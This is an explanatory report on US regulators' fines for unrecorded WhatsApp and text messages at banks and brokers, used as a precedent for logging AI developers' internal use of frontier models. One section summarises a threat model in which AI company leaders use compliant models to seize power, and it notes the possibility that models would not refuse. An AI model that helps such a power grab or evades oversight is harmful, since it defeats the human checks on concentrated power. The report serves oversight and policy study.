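# Fines for unrecorded messages on Wall Street as a precedent for recording AI executives' use of frontier models

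## What must financial firms record, and why ask the same of AI executives?

Financial firms in the United States must keep copies of their business communications and give them to government inspectors on request. Between December 2021 and January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined banks, brokers and investment advisers more than two billion dollars for breaking these recordkeeping rules. Staff had discussed business over WhatsApp, Signal and text messages on personal phones, and their firms had no copies. Lawyers call such unarchived business messages off-channel communications.

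Many of the people who sent the unrecorded messages were senior, including, at JPMorgan, supervisors whose job was to enforce the firm's ban on such messages. The fines therefore bear on whether a legal duty to keep records, enforced from outside, can bind the people at the top of any company. Some researchers now ask this about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies can give their own executives access to the models, and a record of what the executives do with them exists only if the company chooses to keep one or a law requires it.

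### The regulators and the firms on their registers

The SEC oversees the markets in securities, mainly stocks and bonds. The firms registered with it include broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, and investment advisers, which charge a fee to advise on or manage investments.

The CFTC oversees derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or wheat, or an interest rate. Futures commission merchants take customers' orders for futures and hold the money that backs them. Swap dealers trade swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a rate or a price. A large bank usually has subsidiaries registered in several of these categories, so a single trader's message can fall under more than one set of rules.

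The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body. It is a not-for-profit organization that registers with the SEC and holds broker-dealers to rules that protect investors, according to a 2026 note on Mondaq by the law firm Benesch. FINRA inspects its member firms and can fine them for breaking its own rules or the SEC's.

All of these firms must register to do their business lawfully, and registration requires them to keep records and let inspectors read them.

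### What each rule captures

The oldest rules apply to broker-dealers. Section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC require whatever records it finds necessary in the public interest or to protect investors. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement* (2025), written for a periodic review of paperwork burden, dates the two resulting rules to 1940. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets out what it must preserve and for how long.

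Most of the broker-dealer fines were for violating Rule 17a-4(b)(4). The rule, published in eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) under *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a broker-dealer to keep the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all communications it sends, including internal ones, "relating to its business as such". The firm must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

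The rule does not fully define "business as such". Its definitions paragraph specifies only that the phrase includes security-based swap activity (swaps on a single company's shares or debt, for example). Elsewhere in the rule, the same words appear next to bills and financial statements, where they clearly separate the firm's own books from an employee's private ones. The line is harder to draw for messages, because people at work write to each other about clients, colleagues, pay and football in the same thread. The scope of the phrase was later litigated.

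Paragraph (b)(4) counts recordings of telephone calls as communications where the law on security-based swaps already requires a firm to keep them, but it does not generally require firms to record conversations. It also makes no exception for personal devices or seniority, so a managing director's text to a client is as much a required record as a junior clerk's email.

Paragraph 17a-4(j) requires a firm to promptly give an SEC representative legible, true, complete and current copies of the records it must preserve. Other provisions guard against tampering by requiring an electronic archive either to log every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the identity of whoever made it, or to hold the records in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase. A member of senior management, or an unaffiliated outside party with access to the archive, must also sign a promise to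 supply the records if the firm fails to. An executive who signs may appoint others to help but remains responsible for supplying the records. The duty covers only access to the archive, not the executive's own texting, but it puts a named senior person under an obligation to the regulator.

Investment advisers have a shorter list. Rule 204-2 under the Investment Advisers Act, which eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers* sets out in full, covers only written communications, and only those on particular subjects:

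- recommendations and advice, whether the adviser gave them or only proposed them;
- the receipt, payment or delivery of money or securities;
- the placing or execution of orders to buy or sell a security;
- the performance of managed accounts, portfolios or recommendations.

An adviser must keep these records for five years from the end of the fiscal year in which the last entry was made, and must produce them promptly when the SEC asks. Rule 204-2 also refers to the adviser's business "as such", but only for bills and written agreements, not in its paragraph on communications. If two portfolio managers at an adviser argued by text about whether to open a London office, they would probably not create a record that the rule requires. At a broker-dealer, the same exchange would very likely be a required record.

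The CFTC's Regulation 1.35 sets recordkeeping duties for futures commission merchants, among others. According to the CFTC's 2012 release, they must keep written messages about prices, orders and trading that lead to a transaction, whatever the medium, and the release explicitly lists mobile devices. The regulation also covers oral communications, so futures commission merchants must record the relevant phone calls.

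The recording rules have since narrowed. The CFTC (2015) released commodity trading advisors, who advise clients on derivatives, from recording calls because it judged that the cost outweighed the benefit. It also released unregistered exchange members from keeping text messages. A trade group for asset managers asked for the same relief on texts, arguing that the technology to archive them did not exist. The agency refused, reasoning that asset managers' written records matter more because they may act as intermediaries for customers. The heaviest duties therefore fell on firms that stand between customers and the market, while the agency was willing to accept less complete records from everyone else to reduce costs.

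Swap dealers have their own pair of regulations, both in eCFR's *Reporting, Recordkeeping, and Daily Trading Records Requirements for Swap Dealers*. Regulation 23.202, the counterpart of 1.35, requires a swap dealer to keep all oral and written communications that lead to the execution of a swap and to log the time of each quotation to the nearest minute. Regulation 23.201 is broader. It requires "full, complete, and systematic records of all activities" related to the firm's business as a swap dealer, including the minutes of its governing body, the job descriptions of its senior supervisors, and complaints about its staff. The rule expressly covers the boardroom, but the records it requires there are formal documents such as minutes and presentations.

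Regulation 1.31, published in eCFR as *Regulatory records; retention and production*, generally requires firms to keep these records for five years, or one year for oral communications. Firms must keep records of a swap itself until five years after the swap ends. The CFTC and the Department of Justice may inspect the records, and the firm must produce them promptly and at its own expense.

### Three messages from one phone

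Suppose a trader at a large bank sends three messages from a personal phone. The trader suggests lunch at half past twelve to a colleague, quotes a price to a client, and complains to the same colleague about their boss. The answers below about which messages the bank must record are readings of the rules' wording, and a lawyer could argue with some of them.

| Message | Rule 17a-4(b)(4): broker-dealer | Rule 204-2: investment adviser | Regulations 1.35 and 23.202: futures merchant, swap dealer | Regulation 23.201: swap dealer |
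|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch plan | No | No | No | No |
| Price quote | Yes | Yes, if it forms part of advice or an order | Yes, if it leads to a trade | Probably, even without a trade |
| Complaint about the boss | Only if it concerns the firm's business | No | No | Only if it concerns trading conduct or regulatory duties and reaches the firm |

None of the rules cover messages between colleagues that only arrange lunch. If one colleague replies that a client's treasurer is coming to talk about a bond issue, the thread becomes a business communication under the broker-dealer rules.

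The differences between the rules start to matter with the price quote. Suppose the client reads it and does nothing. A broker-dealer must still keep the quote, since quoting prices on securities is part of its business. Regulations 1.35 and 23.202 cover communications that lead to a trade, which this one did not. But nobody knows when sending a quote whether it will lead to a trade, so a firm that wants to comply has to capture them all.

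A trader's complaint about the boss is hard to classify. If the message says that the boss told the desk to hide a loss, it is clearly about the broker-dealer's "business as such". If it says that the boss shouts at people, the connection is hard to see, though an SEC lawyer might argue that managing a trading desk is part of the business. The CFTC does define complaints for swap dealers, as any formal or informal grievance, criticism or concern, in any format, about trading conduct or the firm's regulatory obligations. That would cover a complaint about a hidden loss but usually not one about shouting. The complaint must also be "communicated to" the swap dealer, so a remark to a friend at the next desk may not count. If the trader wrote to the compliance department instead, the firm would have to record the complainant's name, the substance of the complaint and how it was resolved.

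A firm cannot run this analysis on each message before someone sends it, so the workable approach is to archive whole channels, including the chatter, and forbid business on any others. Most large firms' policies did this, and the off-channel cases are about people who did business on other channels anyway.

### Why regulators want the records, and the duty to supervise

Regulators argue that they need these records because they inspect firms after the fact. No SEC official listens while a broker talks to a client, so inspectors have to work out from what people wrote whether the broker misled the client or gave a better price to a friend. The SEC has long described broker-dealers' records as its primary means of monitoring compliance with the securities laws. The CFTC says the records required by Regulation 1.35 help it "detect and deter" abuse, fraud and manipulation, and it calls searchable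 written records "an important tool". For swaps, Congress wrote the purpose into the statute. The CFTC's 2010 proposal for the swap dealer rules quotes the requirement of a "complete audit trail" from which an investigator can reconstruct a trade.

A firm therefore breaks the rules by failing to keep a required message, whatever the message said. The agency does not have to show that the missing message concealed a fraud, which it usually could not do without the text.

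Financial firms have a duty to supervise their staff that is separate from their duty to keep records. The SEC can sanction a broker-dealer or an adviser that failed reasonably to supervise a person who then broke the securities laws. A firm has a defence under the statute if it had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the breach, applied them, and had no reason to think that staff were ignoring them. The CFTC's *Swap Dealer and Major Swap Participant Recordkeeping Reporting and Duties Rules* (2012) impose a supervisory duty on swap dealers under the heading "Diligent Supervision", separately from the provisions on records. FINRA also requires its members to maintain a supervisory system and to review staff correspondence.

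One unarchived text can therefore produce two violations, one for failing to keep the record and one for failing to supervise staff. Benjamin Edwards, a broker-dealer, banned its staff from texting about business, but FINRA found that it had no process for checking whether they obeyed, according to Benesch's note on Mondaq. In early 2026 the firm agreed to a censure and a $750,000 fine. The written ban was no defence without someone checking phones, or at least asking staff about them. The matter came to light through a private dispute over the recruitment of a competitor's staff, in which arbitrators had sanctioned the firm for producing only some of the text messages they had ordered it to hand over.

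Supervision matters most at the top of a firm. A junior trader's boss can ask to see the trader's phone, but it is much less clear who can ask to see the boss's phone.

### Internal use of frontier models

Internal use is the use of an AI model by its developer's own staff. It can begin before the public release, sometimes long before, and staff may work with fewer restrictions than customers, such as a version that refuses fewer requests or runs with far more computing power. A usage log is a stored record of who used the model, when, what they asked and what it answered. Such logs are technically easy to produce because each request to a centrally hosted model passes through the developer's servers. It is harder to settle who can read the log, who can delete it, and whether anyone can keep their own requests out of it. An executive who had logging switched off for one account, or ran a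 private copy of the model on a separate machine, would be doing something close to what the bankers did with WhatsApp.

The worry about leaders in particular comes from research on concentration of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, and they counted the heads of AI companies among the people who might be able to try. They reasoned that leaders have always needed other people. A chief executive who wants to deceive a regulator, spy on a rival or manipulate an election has to involve staff, who can refuse, leak or testify. If AI models can do the work of those staff, that check weakens. The argument is a forecast and does not rest on a known case of an executive using a model this way. Its strength depends largely on how soon models can replace trusted people in sensitive work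 and on whether the models would refuse.

Missing records seem harder to recover in the AI case than in the financial one. The recipient's phone usually has a copy of a text message, which an investigator may find even if the firm archived nothing. A prompt to an in-house model has no human recipient, so if the developer keeps no log, there may be no copy at all.

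## How did the enforcement campaign unfold, and what did it cost?

The campaign began with messages kept by a third party outside JPMorgan. The CFTC was investigating some of the bank's trading, and had subpoenaed its communications, when these messages revealed that JPMorgan traders were using WhatsApp and personal texts. Some of the messages fell within the subpoenas. The CFTC (2021) reported that when its staff raised the matter, the bank replied that it knew of widespread and longstanding use of such channels. On 17 December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC to settle.

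### From one bank to the whole industry

When the SEC announced the first case, against JPMorgan, it said its findings there had led it to open investigations at other firms (*JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*, 2021). It also published an email address where firms could report themselves.

Because failing to keep a required message is a violation regardless of its content, investigators could look for the same failure at one firm after another. The firms did much of the searching themselves by collecting messages from the personal devices of a sample of their bankers and traders. Several of the CFTC's cases, like JPMorgan's, began when an investigation into trading turned up messages on personal phones.

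The first group settlement came on 27 September 2022, when the SEC (2022) charged 16 firms from eleven financial groups, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Bank of America, and the CFTC (2022) settled with the same groups. In 2023 the agencies turned to more foreign banks and to mid-sized American firms. The SEC (2023) settled with HSBC and Scotia Capital in May. In August the SEC (2023) charged 11 firms, with Wells Fargo's firms paying the most, while the CFTC (2023) settled with Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Bank of Montreal. At the end of September the SEC (2023) charged ten more brokers and advisers. On the same day the SEC (2023) charged two credit rating agencies, DBRS and Kroll, which must also keep records of their business communications.

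The 2024 rounds reached much smaller firms and firms less involved in trading. The firms in the SEC's February announcement, *Sixteen Firms to Pay More Than $81 Million Combined* (2024), included the securities arms of life insurers such as Northwestern Mutual. In March the CFTC (2024) settled with U.S. Bank and the broker Oppenheimer. In April the SEC charged a single adviser, Senvest Management. The law firm BCLP's *SEC enforcement sweep regarding off channel communications net 26 more settlements* counts that case among the recent settlements in the same initiative.

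The year's largest round followed on 14 August, when 26 firms settled with the SEC, including brokerages for ordinary savers such as Edward Jones and Raymond James (SEC, *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined*, 2024). That day the CFTC (2024) settled with TD Bank and Cowen, and separately with Truist Bank. In September the SEC (2024) charged six rating agencies, including Moody's and S&P. The SEC (2024) then charged 12 municipal advisors, which advise towns, states and other public bodies on issuing bonds. Another 12 brokers and advisers settled a week later (SEC, *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined*, 2024). In the same week the CFTC settled with Piper Sandler (CFTC, 2024) and the Canadian bank CIBC (CFTC, 2024).

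The SEC's last round came on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration. The SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) lists nine investment advisers and three broker-dealers, including affiliates of the private equity groups Blackstone, KKR and Apollo. Choe and Patrone, lawyers at Milbank, noted in March 2026 that the SEC had brought no similar action since. The CFTC continued slightly longer. The law firm Steptoe's *CFTC settles first compliance related charges with swap dealers* describes three more orders under Acting Chairman Caroline Pham, against Banco Santander, BNY Mellon and a foreign swap dealer.

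In the table below, the SEC's firm counts include affiliates, which often shared one penalty, so the last column gives the smallest and largest penalty on any one group.

| Date | Agency | Firms | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Dec 2021 | SEC | 1 | $125m | single penalty |
| 17 Dec 2021 | CFTC | 1 | $75m | single penalty |
| 27 Sept 2022 | SEC | 16 | $1,110m | $10m–$125m |
| 27 Sept 2022 | CFTC | 11 | $711m | $6m–$100m |
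| 11 May 2023 | SEC | 2 | $22.5m | $7.5m–$15m |
| May 2023 | CFTC | 2 | $45m | $15m–$30m |
| 8 Aug 2023 | SEC | 11 | $289m | $9m–$125m |
| 8 Aug 2023 | CFTC | 5 | $266m | $6m–$75m |
| 29 Sept 2023 | SEC | 10 | $79m | $2.5m–$35m |
| 29 Sept 2023 | SEC (rating agencies) | 2 | $10m | $4m–$6m |
| Sept 2023 | CFTC | 1 | $20m | single penalty |
| 9 Feb 2024 | SEC | 16 | $81.25m | $1.25m–$16.5m |
| 19 Mar 2024 | CFTC | 2 | $7m | $1m–$6m |
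| 14 Aug 2024 | SEC | 26 | $392.75m | $0.4m–$50m |
| 14 Aug 2024 | CFTC | 3 | $81m | $3m–$75m |
| 3 Sept 2024 | SEC (rating agencies) | 6 | $49.35m | $0.1m–$20m |
| 17 Sept 2024 | SEC (municipal advisors) | 12 | $1.36m | $0.04m–$0.32m |
| 23–24 Sept 2024 | CFTC | 2 | $32m | $2m–$30m |
| 24 Sept 2024 | SEC | 12 | $88.2m | $0–$35m |
| 13 Jan 2025 | SEC | 12 | $63.1m | $0.6m–$12m |

### What the totals count

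The SEC's September 2022 penalties totaled $1.11 billion. Eight groups paid $125 million each, two paid $50 million each and one paid $10 million.

The table's SEC rows add up to about $2.31 billion, excluding Senvest. This is consistent with Choe and Patrone, who put the SEC's fines at more than $2 billion from approximately 100 actions. The number of actions depends on how affiliates are counted. The table covers 126 firms on the SEC's side, which settled in 92 groups. In August 2023 the SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, cited 30 actions and over $1.5 billion. He was evidently counting firms, since the first four SEC rounds in the table total 30 firms and $1.55 billion.

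The widely quoted $1.091 billion is the CFTC's running total as of August 2023 for 18 institutions: JPMorgan, the eleven groups of 2022, the four banks that settled that August, Scotia and HSBC. Scotia paid the CFTC $15 million, according to the Reuters report *HSBC, Scotiabank hit with US penalties over employees' use of personal devices* (Prentice, 2023). That leaves $30 million for HSBC, whose CFTC case also involved manipulative trading.

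The $1.091 billion excludes Wedbush, a broker that settled with the CFTC on the same August day as the four banks. Kristin Johnson, a CFTC commissioner at the time, put that day's penalties at $266 million including Wedbush, compared with $260 million for the four banks alone. By 24 September 2024, the CFTC's total had reached $1.237 billion from 27 institutions. The table's figures for Interactive Brokers ($20 million) and HSBC ($30 million) are what remains after subtracting the known penalties from the agency's totals.

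The SEC and CFTC together imposed about $3.55 billion in fines, not counting the CFTC's three later orders. The figure "more than two billion dollars" covers only the SEC's fines, and "about $3 billion" for both agencies is out of date. The combined total rose from $2.84 billion to $3.31 billion on 14 August 2024. These figures exclude what firms paid their lawyers and consultants.

A few large banks paid most of the money. Ten groups (JPMorgan, the eight largest payers of 2022, and Wells Fargo) paid the SEC $125 million each, which together made up 54% of its total. Thirteen institutions paid the CFTC $75 million or more each, which together came to about $1 billion, or 81% of its total. The later SEC rounds brought in many more firms but far less money.

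Johnson (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, called the penalties appropriate given how long-running and widespread the conduct was. But she wrote that the CFTC "must think hard about additional policies to deter this type of misconduct". By then the agency had fined 18 institutions.

### How the agencies set the price

Neither agency gave a formula for the fines in its announcements, so the reasons for their size have to be inferred from the pattern of penalties and from occasional remarks by officials.

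The size of the firm seems to have mattered most in setting fines. Three municipal advisors paid $40,000 each, while the biggest banks paid more than 3,000 times as much. Within a class of firms, the SEC often charged everyone the same. Eight banking groups each paid $125 million in September 2022, though they are unlikely to have had exactly equal numbers of missing messages. Four large retail brokerages paid $50 million each in August 2024, and Moody's and S&P paid $20 million each a few weeks later. The fines look like tiers set by the kind and size of firm, with the details of each case making little difference.

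DBRS is the clearest example of a firm's size affecting its fine more than its conduct did. In 2022, during a rollout of new devices, at least 19 of its analytical employees wiped their company phones at the firm's direction and with its compliance department's approval. DBRS paid $6 million for its recordkeeping failures. Fitch, a larger rating agency, paid $8 million a year later, and the SEC's announcement of that settlement mentioned no wiped phones.

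Each agency also seems to have measured a bank's size by the part of the business that the agency oversees. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and most of the other large banks paid the SEC $125 million and the CFTC $75 million. Several foreign banks paid more to the CFTC than to the SEC. BNP Paribas and Société Générale each paid the CFTC $75 million and the SEC $35 million, while TD paid the CFTC $75 million and the SEC $30 million. This is probably because these banks dealt heavily in swaps but had smaller securities businesses in the United States.

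Grewal said in September 2024 that widespread and longstanding failures could also bring "robust civil penalties", especially if they compromised a firm's answers to SEC subpoenas. JPMorgan fit that description. It had often not searched employees' personal devices when the SEC subpoenaed documents, and it acknowledged that the agency had permanently lost some evidence as a result.

The January 2025 round fits the same account. In earlier rounds the SEC had usually called the use of unapproved channels "pervasive and longstanding", but it dropped those words this time. Blackstone, KKR, Apollo, Carlyle and TPG, some of the world's largest private equity groups, paid between $8.5 million and $12 million each. The narrower recordkeeping rule for advisers may also have helped them, though it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the rule, from milder conduct or from a change in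 what the SEC was willing to ask for.

Cooperation alone had little visible effect on the penalties. All 16 firms in the 2022 round cooperated by collecting messages from staff phones, and eight groups still paid $125 million each. The CFTC acknowledged CIBC's cooperation and remediation in its order, and the bank paid $30 million. S&P Global (2024) announced that the SEC had recognized its remedial acts and cooperation, but it paid the same $20 million as Moody's. Each might have paid more without cooperating, but there is no way to check. Two small rating agencies, A.M. Best and Demotech, did benefit from significant early efforts to comply, as the SEC did not require them to hire a compliance consultant.

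### What reporting oneself was worth

Firms that reported their own violations to the SEC paid much less. Eleven of the 92 groups in the SEC rounds did so, and together they paid about $40 million, less than RBC alone paid in August 2024. The table below compares them with the other firms in the same round. It leaves out May 2023 because both firms in that round, HSBC ($15 million) and Scotia ($7.5 million), had reported themselves.

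| SEC round | Firms that reported themselves | Median penalty of the others | Range of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Sept 2023 | Perella Weinberg $2.5m | $10m | $8m–$35m |
| 9 Feb 2024 | Huntington $1.25m | $10m | $8m–$16.5m |
| 14 Aug 2024 | Truist $5.5m, Cetera $4.5m, Hilltop $1.6m | $18m | $0.4m–$50m |
| 24 Sept 2024 | Canaccord $1.25m, Regions $0.75m, Qatalyst nothing | $2m | $0.3m–$35m |
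| 13 Jan 2025 | PJT $0.6m | $8.5m | $4m–$12m |

These medians overstate the discount if the firms that came forward were also smaller, as some of them probably were. A few small firms that did not come forward paid less than Truist. Haitong's American broker, for example, paid $400,000 in the same round.

Comparisons between similar firms suggest that self-reporting reduced fines by at least three quarters, and often by closer to nine tenths. Huntington and KeyCorp are both regional banks based in Ohio, and their securities arms settled on the same day. Huntington's, which had reported itself, paid $1.25 million, and KeyCorp's paid $10 million. Among investment banks that mainly advise on mergers, the SEC fined Houlihan Lokey $15 million and Moelis $10 million in August 2023 and credited neither with self-reporting. Three others did report themselves: Perella Weinberg paid $2.5 million, PJT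 paid $600,000 and Qatalyst paid nothing.

A discount of that size should have persuaded more firms to report. If Huntington expected to pay $10 million, as KeyCorp did, once the SEC found the violations, reporting was cheaper whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above one in eight. The rounds of 2022 and 2023 must have pushed most firms' estimates well above that. Yet 81 of the 92 groups got no credit for reporting themselves. Some were probably already under investigation and so too late, since Grewal praised firms that had come forward before the staff's investigation began. Others may not have sampled their executives' phones because they would have had to deal with what they found.

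According to the CFTC (2024), Truist read the agency's published orders against other firms, surveyed its own senior employees, found likely violations and promptly reported them. The bank had already required its swap dealer staff to attest regularly that they did not text about business, and the survey showed that these attestations were unreliable. Truist paid the CFTC $3 million. U.S. Bank, which did not report itself, had paid $6 million in March 2024, so self-reporting may have cut the penalty by about half, though a comparison of two banks is weak evidence.

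Credit for self-reporting to one agency did not carry over to the other. The CFTC's enforcement director described Truist as the only firm to have reported itself to his division, although the SEC had already reduced Scotia's penalty for coming forward. Scotia paid the CFTC twice what it paid the SEC.

### Why the admissions were unusual

Companies normally settle with the SEC "without admitting or denying" its findings. An admission can help customers or shareholders who later sue, so companies' lawyers resist it, and the agency usually gives way to avoid a trial. In the off-channel cases, however, the SEC insisted on admissions. JPMorgan admitted both the facts and that it had broken the law, and the SEC obtained similar admissions in every later round in the table.

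On 29 September 2023, DBRS settled two SEC orders. It admitted the findings in the recordkeeping order and paid $6 million. It paid $2 million to settle the other order, over how it had rated certain mortgage-backed securities, without admitting or denying the findings.

The CFTC also obtained admissions, with some exceptions. In September 2022, Bank of America and Nomura admitted most of the facts but neither admitted nor denied certain findings. Bank of America's $100 million penalty was the CFTC's largest of the campaign.

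Firms probably agreed to admit these violations more readily because doing so was much less damaging than admitting to misleading investors. The messages were on their employees' phones, so there was little to dispute. An unarchived text also does not by itself lose a client money, so a private plaintiff has no obvious loss to claim.

The admissions make the facts in these orders more reliable than the allegations in an ordinary settlement, but lawyers on both sides negotiated the wording and no court tested it.

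## What did senior staff do, and how did investigators find out?

JPMorgan admitted that dozens of its managing directors and senior supervisors had discussed business on personal phones, breaking the ban they were supposed to enforce. Managing directors typically run trading desks or look after large clients, and they usually rank below the top executive committee. The CFTC found that one managing director at Bank of America had told his traders to delete their messages while the agency was investigating his desk.

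### Supervisors in the chat at JPMorgan

InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan to pay $125 million penalty over messaging apps* reports that in April 2019 executives on the desk that traded high-grade corporate debt set up a WhatsApp group and invited 19 members of the desk to join. Over the next eight months the group of 20 exchanged at least 1,100 messages about investment strategy, client meetings and market trends. That is only six or seven messages per trading day, so the chat was probably secondary to the desk's recorded channels.

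Other staff texted much more. The SEC found that an executive director on the capital markets desk, one rank below managing director, exchanged more than 2,400 texts between November 2019 and November 2020, about nine or ten per working day. Staff exchanged more than 21,000 messages outside the bank's systems about a single client's business. An inspector reading the bank's archive on that client would have seen none of them and might not have noticed that anything was missing.

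JPMorgan had staff attest once a year that they were following the policy, but this uncovered none of the violations. An employee who is texting clients has a strong reason to sign, because refusing would amount to admitting it. Closer supervision might have caught some of it, but executives on the credit desk had set up the WhatsApp group themselves, so a junior trader who objected would have had to complain to someone above them.

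Supervisors' own texting also made it easier to hold the banks liable for failing to supervise. Under the test in the CFTC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank NA* (2023), repeated breaches that a diligent system should have caught are evidence of a failure to supervise. A bank could hardly argue that its system worked when the managers who ran it were breaking the policy, as Wells Fargo admitted some of its managers had.

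### The desk head at Bank of America

The CFTC's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A*, the September 2022 order that settled the bank's case, gives the fullest account of one senior person's conduct. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings about the desk head's instructions and the deletions, but it admitted that traders on the desk kept using unapproved channels for several months after the CFTC first raised the matter. It also agreed that the CFTC could treat every finding as true in the CFTC's own later proceedings, so withholding some admissions mainly protected the bank against other parties, such as private plaintiffs.

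From about autumn 2015, some traders on the swaps desk ran a group chat by ordinary text message. In late 2020 or early 2021 the desk head, a managing director, told several subordinates to move to WhatsApp. He also reminded them orally to routinely delete messages from their phones, as he did. One trader told a colleague in December 2020 that the desk used WhatsApp all the time and regularly deleted the conversations.

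The desk head's instructions to delete messages became more frequent in the first quarter of 2021. On a Sunday morning at the end of February he called a broker at another firm and told him to delete the messages between them. He also asked the broker to have a co-worker, who had been messaging one of the bank's traders, do the same. The broker deleted his messages. In early March the desk head asked him to switch to Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. The same week he texted a broker at a second firm "no more sms" and "delete all", and asked him to use Signal too. He then started a Signal group with three of his own traders and had one of them set the messages to disappear after a day.

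By then the bank knew that the CFTC was investigating some of the desk's trading. The CFTC did not say whether the desk head also knew. The timing suggests that he did, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for calling a broker on a Sunday to ask for a deletion. But the agency charged only the bank in this order, and only with recordkeeping and supervision failures.

In May 2021 CFTC staff told the bank that they wanted to interview the desk head about off-channel messages. At about the same time, he turned off the one-day deletion and began telling his traders to use recorded channels. But the Signal group continued until August and exchanged approximately 250 more messages. Some discussed specific trades and positions, and in some the traders asked for the desk head's approval or advice before they traded. Supervision of the desk was therefore partly taking place in the unrecorded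 chat, and the bank's archive would have been an incomplete record of who had approved those trades.

The CFTC could count those 250 messages only because the desk head had turned off deletion. The messages the group sent between March and May are gone, and nobody can say how many there were.

Starting in 2020, the bank issued phones that let staff text in a form it could monitor, and traders on this desk had them but used their own phones anyway. The CFTC added that Signal's encryption would have made the messages "effectively unmonitorable" even if the bank had known about them, so the bank's best chance of stopping the practice was to check how its traders were using their phones.

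The bank had already reviewed the messaging of eleven employees in 2018 and found that a managing director who co-headed global trading in interest-rate products had hundreds of messages on unapproved channels. The bank admitted this finding. Three years later it was still not checking whether traders used the phones it had given them. The CFTC alerted the bank to the desk head's off-channel messages in May 2021, but he went on supervising the desk until he resigned in 2022.

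### Deletion at Nomura and Senvest

In March 2019, the CFTC was investigating trading at the Japanese bank Nomura and asked several traders to preserve their messages. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Nomura Global Financial Products Inc* (2022), a senior trader then deleted WhatsApp and other messages that the request covered. He claimed in sworn testimony, and through a letter from his lawyer, that he had complied. He also encouraged other traders, including the head of his desk, to delete messages, and some traders on the desk did. Nomura neither admitted nor denied these findings.

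Nomura did admit the findings about the rest of the firm. In 2019, after the CFTC had subpoenaed numerous employees and found business messages on the phones of dozens of them, the bank acknowledged that unapproved messaging was pervasive and described steps it had taken or planned to take. In March 2022 CFTC staff asked again, and Nomura disclosed that the practice had continued past 2019. Its own review found that staff had sent such messages until at least September 2021, about two years after the bank learned of the CFTC's scrutiny.

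Senvest Management, an investment adviser in New York, admitted the facts in the SEC's *In the Matter of Senvest Management, LLC* (2024). Three senior officers and a managing director sent and received thousands of texts about the firm's business, including recommendations and advice about securities. At least three senior officers had set their personal phones to delete messages after 30 days, so neither Senvest nor the SEC could work out how many unrecorded messages there had been or what they were about.

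Setting messages to delete after 30 days is much weaker evidence of intent than the Bank of America desk head's Sunday phone call. People choose such settings for privacy or to save space, and the SEC did not find that the Senvest officers chose theirs to hide anything from regulators. Still, the setting destroyed records the law required the firm to keep, and a regulator who asked for the messages after two months would have been too late.

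Senvest's written controls were stricter than most. Employees acknowledged in writing each year that they had read, understood and followed the compliance manual, which banned work texts. In an emergency they could use another channel if they reported it and copied the messages to their work email. No employee copied any of the off-channel messages. The manual also let the firm inspect personal phones, but it never did so to check compliance in the three years the SEC examined. Senvest was also lax about its staff's personal investments. In one quarter of 2020, a managing director made numerous trades in a personal account without the required clearance, including in a security that a Senvest fund owned. The SEC did not connect those trades to the texts.

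### How investigators found the messages

Investigators could not find off-channel messages in a bank's archive, because the messages had never reached it. At Bank of America and Nomura, as at JPMorgan, the CFTC came across them while investigating each bank's trading.

The process began with an ordinary subpoena for the bank's communications. The bank handed over what it found in its email and chat archives but did not search its traders' personal phones. Bank of America and Nomura both admitted that they had not collected their traders' off-channel messages. The CFTC therefore received documents that could look complete even though those messages were missing.

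The evidence of missing records came from outside the bank. A trade has two sides and often a broker in between, and each may keep a copy of the conversation. Messages from a third party had exposed JPMorgan, and the CFTC also obtained third-party messages in which Nomura's staff discussed business on unapproved channels. For Bank of America, the CFTC reported only that a third party had provided information about the use of apps such as WhatsApp, which may have meant copies of messages or a witness's account.

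CFTC staff then raised the matter with Bank of America in May 2021. They had to raise it again in October, when they expressed serious concerns, before the bank reviewed the desk's messages. In the Nomura case, the agency also went directly to employees. In 2019 it subpoenaed several traders, whose records included WhatsApp messages with brokers, and later that year it subpoenaed numerous other staff. This was probably more effective than asking the bank, which did not hold the messages, but it also alerted the traders that investigators were interested in their own phones.

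Once the agencies knew what to look for, they could learn the most from samples of personal phones. The table shows the results at three banks.

| Bank | Phones sampled | Owners who had broken the bank's policy | Other staff found to have done the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 30 | The vast majority | Dozens |
| Nomura | 30 | The vast majority | Hundreds |
| Wells Fargo | 13 | All | More than 100 |

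A small sample of phones could expose many employees because every text involves at least two people. The 13 phones at Wells Fargo implicated about eight other employees each. At all three banks, the employees exposed this way included senior supervisors or managing directors.

These samples are poor estimates of how many employees broke the rules across a whole bank. The CFTC did not explain how the phones were chosen, and a sample of active traders or suspected texters would exaggerate the problem. The test was also broad, since a single business text broke a bank's policy, and the CFTC's rules required the bank to keep only some of the messages. But the samples could also understate the problem, because an employee who had deleted every message would have looked compliant. The hundreds of additional staff at Nomura are stronger evidence that the practice was common there, because they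 were identified through other people's phones.

Thousands of messages survived, so most of these employees had apparently not tried to destroy them. They texted colleagues and clients the way everyone else does, in breach of a policy that nobody enforced. The CFTC's finding that the practice was not hidden within the banks fits this explanation. The deletions at Bank of America and Nomura seem to be a different and probably rarer kind of conduct, though the samples would have undercounted deletions.

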